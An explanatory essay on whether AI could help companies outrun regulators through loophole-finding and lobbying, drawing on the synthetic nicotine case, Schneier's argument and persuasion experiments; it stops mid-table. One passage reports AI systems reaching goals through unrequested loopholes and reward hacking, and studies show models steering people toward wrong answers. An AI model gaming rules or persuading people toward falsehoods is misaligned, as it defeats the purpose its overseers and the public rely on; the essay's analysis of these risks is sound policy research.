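# Whether advanced AI could let companies outpace regulators in persuasion and legal avoidance

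## The question and the argument behind it

Companies that dislike a rule can lawfully try to change it through lobbying or get around it through legal avoidance. Lobbying is paid or organised effort to influence legislators or officials, either directly or by mobilising the public. Legal avoidance means arranging one's affairs to escape a tax or rule without breaking its wording, unlike evasion, which is illegal. Lobbying and avoidance are old practices that have so far relied on people, mostly lobbyists, lawyers and accountants. In 2020 the security technologist Bruce Schneier began to argue that artificial intelligence could do enough of the search for loopholes that governments could not keep up, and the same worry extends to persuasion.

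### The case of synthetic nicotine

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco products, defined as anything "made or derived from tobacco" and meant for people to consume. In 2016 the FDA extended its control to e-cigarettes, whose nicotine mostly came from tobacco, and makers then needed its authorisation to sell them. In July 2020 it sent warning letters to several companies that lacked authorisation, including Puff Bar. Puff Bar said it was halting sales, as Medical Xpress (2022) recounts, and relaunched in February 2021 with nicotine made in a laboratory.

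The new product did the same job as the old one, but under the 2009 wording it was arguably not a tobacco product. *Synthetic Nicotine*, a briefing for Congress (Sheikh, 2022), estimates that synthesizing nicotine costs three to four times as much as extracting it from tobacco. The expense evidently paid off, since about a quarter of the high-school students who vaped in 2021 said their usual brand was a synthetic-nicotine one.

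A loophole is a gap that lets someone comply with the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. The FDA could have tried to close this one alone by treating laboratory nicotine as a drug, as public health groups urged, but by March 2022 it had not done so, and Congress changed the wording of the law instead. FDA (2022) announced that the agency's authority would cover nicotine from any source as of 14 April 2022. A patch is a change in law, regulation or interpretation that closes a known loophole, and the closing time is the time from the loophole's first use to the patch. Here it was fourteen months, counted from Puff Bar's relaunch.

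The fix lasted about a year and a half. In March 2023, the FDA addressed the new definition in its own regulations (Federal Register, 2023). That same month, Charlie's Holdings announced Spree Bar, an e-cigarette containing 6-methyl nicotine, which is nicotine with one small chemical group added. Shops had it by October, advertised as exempt from FDA authorisation. Jordt, Jabba and colleagues (2023), in *An electronic cigarette pod system delivering 6-methyl nicotine, a synthetic nicotine analog*, bought samples and found that they contained the analogue but no nicotine. They thought the claimed exemption was wrong and saw much the same choices as before. The FDA could call the analogue "nicotine" and defend that reading in court, it could regulate the analogue as a drug, or Congress could amend the law again.

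Three years later, *Toxicity, Chemistry, and Public Health Relevance of Emerging Nicotine Analog Vapes, Pods* (Raghu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) still described the rules as ambiguous. In October 2026, *Synthetic Nicotine Analogue, Nicotine and CBD in US-marketed "Tobacco-Free" Cigarettes* (Jabba, Caceres and colleagues, 2026) reported the analogue in combustible cigarettes. Something similar happened faster in South Korea, where a revised tobacco law took effect on 24 April 2026. By early August, *'Nicotine-free' vapes raise concerns as tests find nicotine, analogues* (Ko, 2026) was reporting on the market that had emerged after the change.

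Reason's *Congress Seems Poised To Let the FDA Ban E-Cigarettes Containing Synthetic Nicotine* objected that the supposed loophole was simply the language Congress had chosen in 2009. The objection has some force, because calling a gap a loophole assumes a view of what the rule was for, and people disagree about that. AI generated the characters in Spree Bar's advertisements, but nothing suggests that it found the loophole, and companies got ahead of the regulator with ordinary chemists and lawyers.

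### Who makes rules, and where companies press on them

In the United States, as in most countries, the legislature passes statutes and gives agencies the power to write detailed regulations with the force of law. Courts settle disputes about what the statutes and regulations mean. Unless a statute sets another procedure, US agencies make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, usually through a process called notice and comment, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021). The agency publishes its proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and names the legal authority for it. Anyone may then comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must review the comments and answer the "significant" ones, and it may change the proposal before publishing the final rule.

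These steps are slow. The Act sets no comment period, but Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) notes that an executive order recommends at least 60 days, and that White House review, for rules that go through it, generally finishes within 90. A final rule then has to wait 30 days after publication before it takes effect, according to the Office of the Federal Register. A rule that goes through all three periods at those lengths waits about six months, on top of the time needed to draft it and answer the comments.

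Companies can try to influence the process at each of these points. They lobby legislators over the statute, send comments to the agency and sue over the resulting rule. Avoidance starts once the rule is in place, although companies can then lobby again to keep a loophole open.

Avoidance and evasion are distinct in principle. Volkswagen, caught in 2015, had illegally cheated on emissions tests by programming its cars to detect the tests and turn on their pollution controls only then, whereas Spree Bar's makers published their reading of the law on their website. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, and officials use the words loosely. The FDA described the switch to synthetic nicotine as an attempt to "evade" regulation, although Congress stepped in because it was unclear whether the old rule applied.

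The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models ("models" for short). Developers train them on huge quantities of text until they can write, converse and reason in words. Many then go through reinforcement learning, in which a program or a person scores the model's outputs and the model learns to produce outputs that score higher. Because lobbying and legal avoidance are largely work with words, such a system can do tasks in both, such as drafting a letter to a senator or proposing a corporate structure.

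### Schneier's argument

In his 2020 essay *Hacking the Tax Code*, Schneier starts by comparing a tax code to a computer program. It takes in a year's financial information and produces an amount owed, and like a program, it has bugs. Some bugs only do damage. A drafting mistake in the 2017 US tax law left bereaved military families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more, and nobody could profit from it. Other bugs are vulnerabilities, the security engineers' term for flaws that someone can exploit. One was the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which arose from the way several countries' laws interacted and used Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to move profits to places with low taxes. In this vocabulary, loopholes are vulnerabilities, avoidance schemes are exploits, and tax lawyers are hackers.

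*The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) extends the comparison to financial regulation, elections and other systems of rules, and adds the argument's key premise, that AI could find hacks faster than institutions can fix them. Finding new hacks has always required "expertise, time, creativity, and luck", and societies built their remedies around that pace. If a machine found hundreds of tax loopholes at once, no existing institution could patch them all in time. *A Hacker's Mind* (2023) repeats the point for a wider audience. Schneier expects defenders to gain in the long run, since legislators could run the same search on a bill before passing it, but he thinks the transition would be dangerous.

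In 2021 Schneier called this science fiction, though "not a stupid science-fiction problem". An AI would need a defined goal, some feedback on its progress and rules in a form that a computer could handle. The ambiguity of legal language made that last requirement hard to meet, but language models have since eased it because they can work on the legal text as it stands. By May 2026, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier (2026) no longer called it science fiction. Models were finding many software flaws, with 271 in the Firefox browser alone, and he expected them to be equally good at finding tax loopholes.

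That inference deserves some caution. An attack on a program either works or fails, and a machine can try thousands and get each result immediately. Whether a tax scheme works depends on what an official or judge decides, perhaps years later, so feedback is slow and costly. Schneier partly grants this, since he expects many of the machine's tricks to fail and leaves attorneys and accountants to pick out the good ones. Some of the scarce human labour therefore stays in the process.

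Legal loopholes also differ from software flaws in how they are patched. A software company normally wants its flaws fixed and can often do it in days. Amending a tax code generally takes years, and the people who profit from the flaw have a say. Schneier's example is carried interest, a provision that lets investment fund managers pay a lower tax rate on much of their income and has survived several administrations' attempts to end it. But some legal patches are quick. When taxpayers tried to get around a new cap on deductions by prepaying their 2018 property taxes in 2017, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, ruled before the year ended that this would not work in most cases. It did not need Congress because it already had the power to interpret the law.

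### The four premises

Schneier does not number his steps. Set out in order, and widened to take in lobbying as well as avoidance, the argument needs four premises:

1. Influence and avoidance are limited by the supply of scarce, skilled labour.
2. AI makes that labour cheap, or does the work better than people can.
3. Companies adopt the AI sooner than governments do.
4. Legislatures, agencies and courts cannot speed up enough to make up the difference.

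The first two would help regulators as much as companies, since agencies are short of good lawyers too. Any lasting advantage for companies has to come from the third and fourth.

Premise 1 is about how lobbying and tax planning work today, so the evidence for it is what they cost, who does them and whether more work produces more results. The nicotine case counts somewhat against it. Sheikh cites a January 2017 press release in which a manufacturer announced that synthetic nicotine is not a tobacco product, and a 2018 law review article on how to close the gap. The idea was therefore public four years before Puff Bar used it. Mass production had long been too expensive, and a cleverer lawyer would not have changed that. Complex tax schemes fit the premise better, because *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) describes them as the product of extensive effort by expensive specialists.

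Evidence for premise 2 comes from experiments that give models and people the same task and compare the results. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* ran a similar test, in which three leading models of 2025 devised tax strategies and a domain expert graded them. None produced workable strategies consistently, although one invented a strategy. Those models are now more than a year old, so the result is better read as a starting point than as the limit of what models can do. Cost and quality also need separate tests, because a model that is worse than a good tax lawyer can still change the market if it costs a thousandth as much.

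Premise 3 is probably the hardest to check, because it would take adoption surveys, purchasing records and disclosures from both sides, and a bank with a profitable new loophole has good reason to keep it secret. Schneier writes that he is "confident" the major investment banks are already running such searches in secret. He may well be right, but he offers no document or witness, so his claim should count as a guess.

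Assessing premise 4 requires knowing when a loophole opened, when officials noticed it and when the patch took effect. Delays vary widely, with fourteen months for synthetic nicotine and a few weeks at most for prepaid property tax. The word "cannot" also covers two obstacles. One is procedure, such as comment periods and drafting time, which better tools or a change in the law could shorten. The other is a lack of political will, which drafting tools can't fix. If AI also makes lobbying more effective, the second obstacle grows, and a company could use one system to find a loophole and another to lobby to keep it open.

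### What "outpace" can mean

Companies could outpace regulators in volume, quality or speed, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Volume means more letters, comments and schemes than officials can read, even if each is no better than what people write now. Schneier expects bots to break the notice-and-comment process this way. Quality means an argument or scheme better than the best human work, and a single one might be enough. Superhuman persuasion is a claim about quality, since it means the ability to change minds or actions more than the best human persuaders can under the same conditions.

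Speed here means how soon a new workaround follows the last patch. With nicotine, the law took fourteen months to catch up and then held for eighteen, so the rule worked as intended for a little over half the time. If AI had cut those eighteen months to two and the law had still taken fourteen to catch up, the rule would have worked for about an eighth of the time. Law tends to change more slowly than the conduct it governs. This pacing problem is much older than AI, so the useful comparison is with how far behind regulators already are.

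It also matters whether anybody asked for the loophole. A company may feed a model the world's tax codes and tell it to find savings. Or it may give an AI system an ordinary goal, such as higher profit, and the system may reach it through a loophole nobody told it to look for. Schneier gives the example of a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum to stop bumping into furniture and rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with simulated regulations.

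Schneier thinks the unasked kind is more dangerous, because people might never learn that it had happened. It also poses a problem for anti-avoidance rules, which deny the benefit of an arrangement made mainly to escape tax or regulation, because a company could truthfully answer that none of its staff had meant to escape anything. Premise 3 could then hold even if companies never looked for loopholes, as long as they handed ordinary business decisions to AI before regulators had the means to check the results.

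## How companies influence policy today and how much it buys

The argument's first premise is that scarce, skilled labour limits what companies can get from governments. If that holds for lobbying, clients should pay well for such labour and more of it should bring better results. The United States is the easiest place to check, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms to report their clients, fees and staff. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) counted about 37,000 people in the reports for 1999 to 2008 and described federal lobbying as a $4 billion industry. OpenSecrets, a group that tallies the reports, put the total for 2024 at $4.4 billion. The European Union keeps a register too, but organisations declare their costs in broad bands, and most of the careful research is American.

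Researchers disagree about what this money does. Some think groups trade campaign money for legislators' votes. Others think lobbyists persuade legislators with information. A third view is that lobbyists mostly do work for legislators who already agree with them.

### Work for friendly legislators

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, set out the third view to explain behaviour that would be odd if lobbying worked by changing minds or buying votes. Lobbyists spend most of their effort on their allies and seldom approach undecided legislators. Donations also go mostly to allies, and they are small. Political action committees (PACs) collect donations from a company's managers or a union's members and pass them to candidates, and their median gift was well under $1,000. Public interest groups with no money to give still get meetings.

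Their explanation starts with legislators' lack of time. Voting is easy, but shaping a bill means drafting amendments, negotiating and winning over colleagues, and no office can do this on every issue it cares about. A lobbyist who works on one issue all year can supply policy analysis, political intelligence (such as a count of likely votes) and labour. Bertrand and colleagues cite a news report that, during the 2009 health care debate, more than a dozen lawmakers made statements written wholly or partly by lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech.

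The formal model comes from consumer theory. A legislator divides a fixed budget of effort between one issue and everything else, according to their priorities. The lobbyist enlarges the budget without changing those priorities. Suppose an office has 100 staff hours a week and spends 10 of them on sugar prices. A sugar lobbyist hands over finished work that saves the office 20 hours. Because the office divides the saved time in the same proportions as before, only 2 of those hours go to sugar. An office that already spent 60 hours on sugar would add 12. The lobbyist therefore gains most by helping allies who already spend the most time on the issue.

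Help is even more effective when the office must also do some of the work. Hall and Deardorff compare this kind of help to a matching grant. A lobbyist might bring an idea for an amendment, and a staff member then has to drop other work to develop it. Each hour the office spends on the issue now achieves more, so the issue becomes a better use of its time.

Hall and Deardorff's model predicts that lobbying makes allies work harder but has no effect on opponents, and that lobbyists favour allies in powerful positions, such as committee chairs. They built the model to fit the pattern of who gets lobbied, so its success in explaining that pattern is weak evidence for it. The prediction about effort is a better test. They accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, but think the conditions for it are relatively uncommon.

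Hall and Miler (2008) apply the same idea to agencies. Challenging an agency's decision takes a legislator a lot of time for little reward, and lobbyists can do part of the work. The challenge matters because the agency risks an investigation if it ignores the legislator. A company can therefore put pressure on a regulator by helping a friendly legislator prepare a challenge.

### What clients pay lobbyists for

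Many lobbyists are former government insiders, who may be selling their contacts rather than their expertise. Public Citizen's *Revolving Congress* found that 86 of the 198 members who left Congress between 1998 and 2004 became registered lobbyists. People with federal government experience brought in 56 percent of lobbying firms' revenue between 1998 and 2008.

That last figure comes from *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012), which separates the value of a lobbyist's contacts from the value of their expertise. When a senator leaves office, a lobbyist who once worked for that senator loses a contact but keeps their knowledge and skill. The researchers followed former congressional staff through 22 half-year periods and measured how each person's revenue changed when their old boss left office. They compared this with the change for lobbyists from the same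 party and chamber whose old bosses had stayed.

Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 percent when the senator they were tied to left office, or about $182,000 a year for the median lobbyist. The drop came within six months, with no decline beforehand, and three years later revenue was still about 20 percent lower. Lobbyists whose senator had sat on the Finance Committee lost 36 percent. For the House of Representatives as a whole, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, but lobbyists tied to members of Ways and Means, the House's tax committee, lost 35 percent.

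This design compares each person with their earlier self, which removes most of the bias that would arise if able people both got jobs in the Senate and earned more afterwards. The sample is small, though, with 88 lobbyists who lost a senator. Revenue also measures what clients will pay, and they could be overpaying for access that gets them little.

Bertrand and colleagues studied connections and expertise together. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had personally donated to the politician's campaign, and as specialists if their work covered few issues. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, connected lobbyists became more likely to take up defence work, which would be unlikely if they were selling knowledge of health care. Expertise also mattered. Among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, 17 percent of the non-specialists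 belonged to the opposite party, compared with about 26 percent of the specialists, so politicians seem more willing to deal with a lobbyist from the other party who is an expert.

Lobbying fees reflect connections more than expertise. In about 191,000 reports from outside lobbying firms, fees were 3 to 5 percent higher when the team included a relevant specialist and 8 to 10 percent higher when it included someone with a relevant connection. In estimates of what each lobbyist added to fees, connections still earned a premium but specialism did not. Specialists' returns also did not rise when their issue became busy in Congress, because non-specialists moved in to do the work. If knowledge of the issue were scarce, its price should have risen with demand.

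This counts against the first premise, at least for lobbying, although the measures are rough. A lobbyist who works on a narrow range of issues isn't necessarily an expert in them. Large clients may both pay more and prefer connected lobbyists, which would inflate the premium for connections. The fee data also leave out in-house lobbyists, who make up about 40 percent of the total and may do much of the analytical work.

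Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think their results fit theories built on connections better than those built on expertise alone. But connections and expertise can work together. Even in Hall and Deardorff's model, the legislator has to trust the free work that lobbyists provide, and the office already knows a former aide's work.

### Donations and meetings

Researchers have long found it hard to tell whether donations buy access. Groups give to legislators who agree with them, and legislators like meeting people who agree with them, so donors would get more meetings even if the donations had no effect. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem by running an experiment.

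In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 House offices of one party to meet with local members of the group about a bill to ban a chemical. All the members who would attend had donated to political campaigns. Researchers randomly chose 64 offices to receive emails calling them "active political donors", while emails to the other 127 offices called them "concerned constituents".

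Identifying people as donors got them meetings with more senior people but did not make a meeting more likely. In the donor group, 12.5 percent of the offices offered a meeting with a member of Congress or a chief of staff, compared with 2.4 percent in the constituent group. Counting all senior staff, the figures were 18.8 and 5.5 percent. The chance of getting any meeting was about the same, at 52 and 57 percent.

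At the top level, the comparison is between eight offices and three, so the size of the effect is uncertain, although chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The emails never said that anyone had donated to the legislator being contacted, and a large donor who knows the legislator personally may well get more access. The same share of legislators in each group signed on to the bill during the study, but there were only nine in total, too few to show whether the meetings changed anything.

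### Comments and conversations with agencies

Agency rules cover much of what companies care about, and the notice-and-comment process gives everyone a formal chance to influence them. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence was greater when businesses submitted a larger share of the comments.

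The same pattern appears in White House review. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 reviewed rules. Lobbying was associated with changes to the rule, and a change was more likely when only business groups lobbied. There was no such association when only public interest groups lobbied.

Neither result proves that business pressure changed the rules. Companies presumably fight the rules they think they can change, so their success may partly reflect which rules they chose. Haeder and Yackee use a statistical model that tries to correct for this. Companies may also send better comments, since they know what a rule would cost them and how their machines work. When an agency changes a rule in response to a good technical point, the comment process is working as intended.

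Success also depends on what commenters request. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the substance. A change of wording may be all a company needs to gain room to manoeuvre, as the definition of a tobacco product showed.

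Much lobbying happens before an agency has proposed a rule for people to comment on. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee 2012) describes off-the-record conversations in which lobbyists share technical and political information with regulators. The lobbyists may be trying to shape the proposal or keep the subject off the agenda. Studies of comments probably miss some of the most effective lobbying, because researchers have little to count when an agency never proposes a rule.

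Business also has far more contact with agencies than public interest groups do. Remapping Debate's *Regulators don't listen to us* describes a study of the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on hazardous air pollution, which found that the agency had at least 20 times as many contacts with business as with public interest groups. Wendy Wagner, who co-wrote the study, warned against concluding that business fully controlled the outcome. Public interest groups may sometimes try less hard, and an agency may listen to companies at length to protect itself from their lawsuits.

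### What the money returns

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies paid so little for policy if it was for sale. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that the puzzle remained thirty years later. Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government awarded about $134 billion in defence contracts. If donations bought policy at that price, companies would keep giving more until it was no longer a bargain. Yet 40 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had no political action committee (PAC), and only 4 percent of PAC contributions were near the legal limit.

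Ansolabehere and colleagues find that donations buy few votes. They surveyed nearly 40 studies of PAC money and congressional voting, and in three out of four instances the money had no statistically significant effect or pointed the wrong way. They also analyzed the US Chamber of Commerce's scores, which rate House members from 0 to 100 on how often they vote with the business lobby. Across members, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most 2 points, while electing a member of the other party moved the score by more than 30 points. When they followed the same legislators over time, which removes fixed differences in belief, the effect of money disappeared. They conclude that most donors give for the same reasons people give to charity.

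Some of the reviewed evidence suggests that donations do change votes. One study estimated that without the sugar industry's money, the House would have voted 210 to 203 to end the sugar subsidy in 1985. By that estimate, $192,000 in donations protected more than $5 billion over five years. A donation might also shape a bill without changing anyone's vote, by giving a lobbyist access to legislators while the bill is still being drafted.

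Hall and Deardorff point out that interest groups spend more on lobbying Congress than on donations and independent campaign spending combined. Taxes are a natural place to look for the return on lobbying, since according to the Cato Institute they ranked among companies' top three lobbying issues in every year of the decade before its study.

The most famous estimate of the return on lobbying concerns the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which gave multinationals one year to bring foreign earnings home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35. Members of Congress argued that this tax holiday would create more than 500,000 jobs over two years, according to Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) used companies' audited tax disclosures to estimate what the holiday was worth to those that had lobbied for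 it. They found a return of more than $220 for every dollar of lobbying. According to a newspaper report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%*, 93 companies saved a total of more than $62 billion after spending $283 million on lobbying.

The figure is weak evidence of what lobbying caused. It attributes the whole value of the tax holiday to lobbying, which assumes that Congress would not have passed it otherwise. It also comes from a successful campaign and leaves out what companies spend on failed ones. The estimated savings are probably too high, because companies that would otherwise have left their profits abroad would not have paid 35 percent on them. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, call the evidence for such returns "largely descriptive".

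The lobbying could still have been a very good buy. If it raised the holiday's chance of passing by one percentage point, the expected gain was $620 million, a little over twice the cost, and half a point would have been enough to break even.

*Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) studied a broader sample, all US firms with public financial statements. Firms that spent more on lobbying in one year paid a lower effective tax rate, meaning tax as a share of profit, in the next. The paper estimates that a 1 percent increase in lobbying spending lowers the tax rate of the average firm that lobbies by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. Taken literally, this estimate implies that a firm that spent 10 percent more could cut its rate by 5 to 16 points, which is hard to believe.

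The Sunlight Foundation, a group that campaigns for open government, reported a much smaller number in *Lobby more, pay less in taxes* (2012), its analysis of 200 companies. Each extra $1 million of lobbying between 2007 and 2009 was associated with a tax rate 0.07 percentage points lower in 2010. For a company with $2.5 billion in taxable profit, that difference equals $1.75 million a year in tax.

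Both studies have the same selection problem. A company with large foreign operations and a big tax department has more reason to lobby over tax and more ways of avoiding it, so its low tax rate might come from avoidance rather than lobbying. Measuring tax a year after the lobbying, as Richter and colleagues did, rules out some reverse causation but doesn't separate the effect of lobbying from that of avoidance.

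Karam Kang's 2016 study of the energy industry comes closest to solving Tullock's puzzle. Kang collected data on the energy legislation before one Congress and the industry's lobbying on it, then estimated a model in which companies on both sides choose how much to spend. Lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, but its average return was over 130 percent because the policies were worth so much. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how companies choose their spending, because nobody can assign lobbying at random.

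### Why so many campaigns fail

Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), followed a random sample of 98 issues in Washington and found that about 60 percent of campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage because they could stop a bill at any committee, vote or negotiation.

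Money may still influence policy despite its weak link to results. Wealthy interests are often on both sides of an issue, so their spending partly cancels out. The sample also leaves out subjects that never reached the agenda, because it covers only issues that lobbyists were already working on. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) uses a random sample of the same size and period to examine how business does against different opponents. It contrasts the popular picture of almost unlimited business success with research that is "more equivocal".

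Some historical evidence supports the sceptics. *Who has a say in Washington* (Sunlight Foundation, 2014) draws on policy historians' accounts of significant changes under each president since the 1960s. The number of organisations and lobbyists grew dramatically, but the share of changes that historians attributed to interest groups stayed almost the same. The historians often credited advocacy groups, although business groups were far more numerous. If more lobbying labour meant more influence, that share should have risen, but the added influence may have been on details historians don't look at, such as a clause in a tax bill or a rule that an agency quietly dropped.

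The best-known evidence on the other side, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the views of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups. It found that affluent citizens and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none. Critics replied that the affluent and the middle class wanted the same thing on about nine in ten of these proposals, so the estimate depends heavily on the few cases where they disagreed. The proposals also came from national opinion polls, which rarely ask about the technical provisions where a single company has the most to gain.

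The advantage of the status quo makes loopholes much easier to defend. Companies that already use one only have to block attempts to close it, whereas getting a new tax break requires winning at every stage. The tax break for carried interest has survived for years this way.

### Which of these inputs AI could supply

How much AI could add to each channel of influence depends on what is scarce there. A language model can in principle supply analysis or drafting. It can't supply personal relationships, such as a friendship with a senator's chief of staff, and the company still has to provide the money.

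| Channel | Main scarce input | Could AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research, drafting and speeches for allied legislators | Skilled labour | Mostly |
| Detailed comments on proposed rules | Skilled labour and the company's own data | The labour, but not the data |
| Political intelligence | Time to follow public documents, and contacts | Only the part that comes from documents |
| Meetings with senior officials | Trust and the officials' time | No |
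| Donations | Money | No |
| Changing an opponent's mind | Good arguments and trust | The arguments, perhaps |

The studies of fees suggest that lobbyists earn their premium from what is listed in the bottom half of the table. If AI made research and drafting nearly free, companies would produce more of both, but officials would have no more time to read them. Connected lobbyists might then become more valuable, because a legislator with fifty polished memos has to choose whose to read.

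Cheap analysis would help legislators and advocacy groups as well as companies. In Hall and Deardorff's model, lobbyists have influence because legislators are short of staff. A legislative office that can get a decent briefing from its own software would rely less on briefings from lobbyists. Advocacy groups with tiny budgets might gain proportionally more than companies, which can already afford lawyers.

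Some lobbying works partly because it is expensive. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013), in *Protection for Free?*, studied bills to suspend US tariffs and modelled firms as informing legislators both by stating their position and by spending money on lobbying. A company that spends heavily shows that it has a lot at stake, which a statement alone may not do. If a convincing campaign cost almost nothing, officials could learn less from a company's decision to run one.

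AI could make the most difference on issues that companies now ignore because lobbying on them costs too much. Suppose a change to an obscure rule would be worth $5 million to a company, and a campaign would raise the chance of getting it by two percentage points. The expected gain is $100,000, so the campaign isn't worth running at $300,000, but it would be if AI cut the cost to $20,000. Many rules have stakes of that size, and there may be nobody lobbying for the other side on most of them.

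## How persuasive AI is in controlled experiments

The argument's second premise is that AI makes scarce labour cheap or does the work better than people can. To test whether AI is better at persuasion, researchers have had models and people argue the same case to members of the public and measured how much each changed opinions. Public opinion matters to lobbying because companies often collect petition signatures or get voters to write to legislators, though officials themselves may react differently.

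### How researchers measure persuasion

Asking people how convincing they find an argument is a poor test of persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that such ratings rarely match how much the argument changes minds. Better studies measure people's opinions before and after a conversation. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, say from 0 to 100, and software randomly assigns them to a persuasive conversation or a control conversation about something else. They then rate the statement again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, and the control group shows how much ratings change for other reasons, such as people reconsidering their first answer.

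Suppose both groups start at an average of 45. After the conversations, the persuaded group averages 58, a rise of 13, and the control group averages 46, a rise of 1, so the effect is 12 percentage points. Everyone might have moved by 12 points, or a fifth of them by 60, so the figure doesn't mean that 12 percent of people switched sides. Researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later to see whether the effect lasts. If it has shrunk to 3 points by then, a quarter of it has lasted.

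Studies measure persuasion in different units, so comparisons between them can mislead. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which a single conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions spread), or about half a point on a five-point scale. The same conversation shifted the vote in a hypothetical ballot on a specific proposal by 21 percentage points.

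### From a tie to an AI lead

Until recently, experiments usually found AI and humans about equally persuasive. In the first of two experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with participants and argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fee that state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, and five weeks later the two effects were still equal, at a little over half their original size. The second experiment compared a newer Claude model with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and again the model had no advantage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the early studies and found an average difference between models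 and people of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On the same tuition question, the four models in the first round had an average effect of 0.203 on a scale from 0 (opposed or indifferent) to 1 (in favour), compared with 0.135 for a short video of a human advocate. The models therefore won about 20 extra supporters per hundred people, and the video won 13 or 14. The AI effect had risen by half since the 2025 study, while the human effect had hardly changed.

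Better models may not fully explain the difference in results between the 2025 and 2026 tuition experiments. The typical chatbot wrote 258 words per conversation in 2025 and 614 in 2026. The instructions also changed. In 2025 the researchers told the model to keep to an eighth-grade reading level, listen actively and build rapport. In 2026 they told it simply to persuade, or to persuade with information. Nobody ran the old models with the new instructions, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the instructions.

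A conversation also has an advantage over a video, whether a person or an AI is talking, because the speaker can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with 200-word messages from the same models. The conversations were 41 percent more persuasive than the messages for GPT-4o and 52 percent more for GPT-4.5. The models' lead over the human video was similar, at 50 percent, so the format could explain all of it. A fair test would compare the models with people who can also respond to objections.

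### Models against expert persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in a quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while human persuaders earned money for steering them towards an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5 percent of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9 percent when a person did. Claude's lead was larger when the assigned answer was wrong, with quiz takers choosing it 45.7 percent of the time after hearing from Claude and 35.4 percent after hearing from a person. The human persuaders were ordinary workers with no particular skill in persuasion, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies.

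A much harder test came in June 2026 from researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with people who had a record of persuading. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, then chatted by text with a partner without being told whether it was a person or a machine. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The three studies of attitudes together cover 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people.

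The human persuaders came from four groups, with random crowd workers as the baseline. The second group was 87 top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third was 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue and had about eight paid hours to research them. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The top persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000, except among the random workers, where the best performers got £10.

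| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
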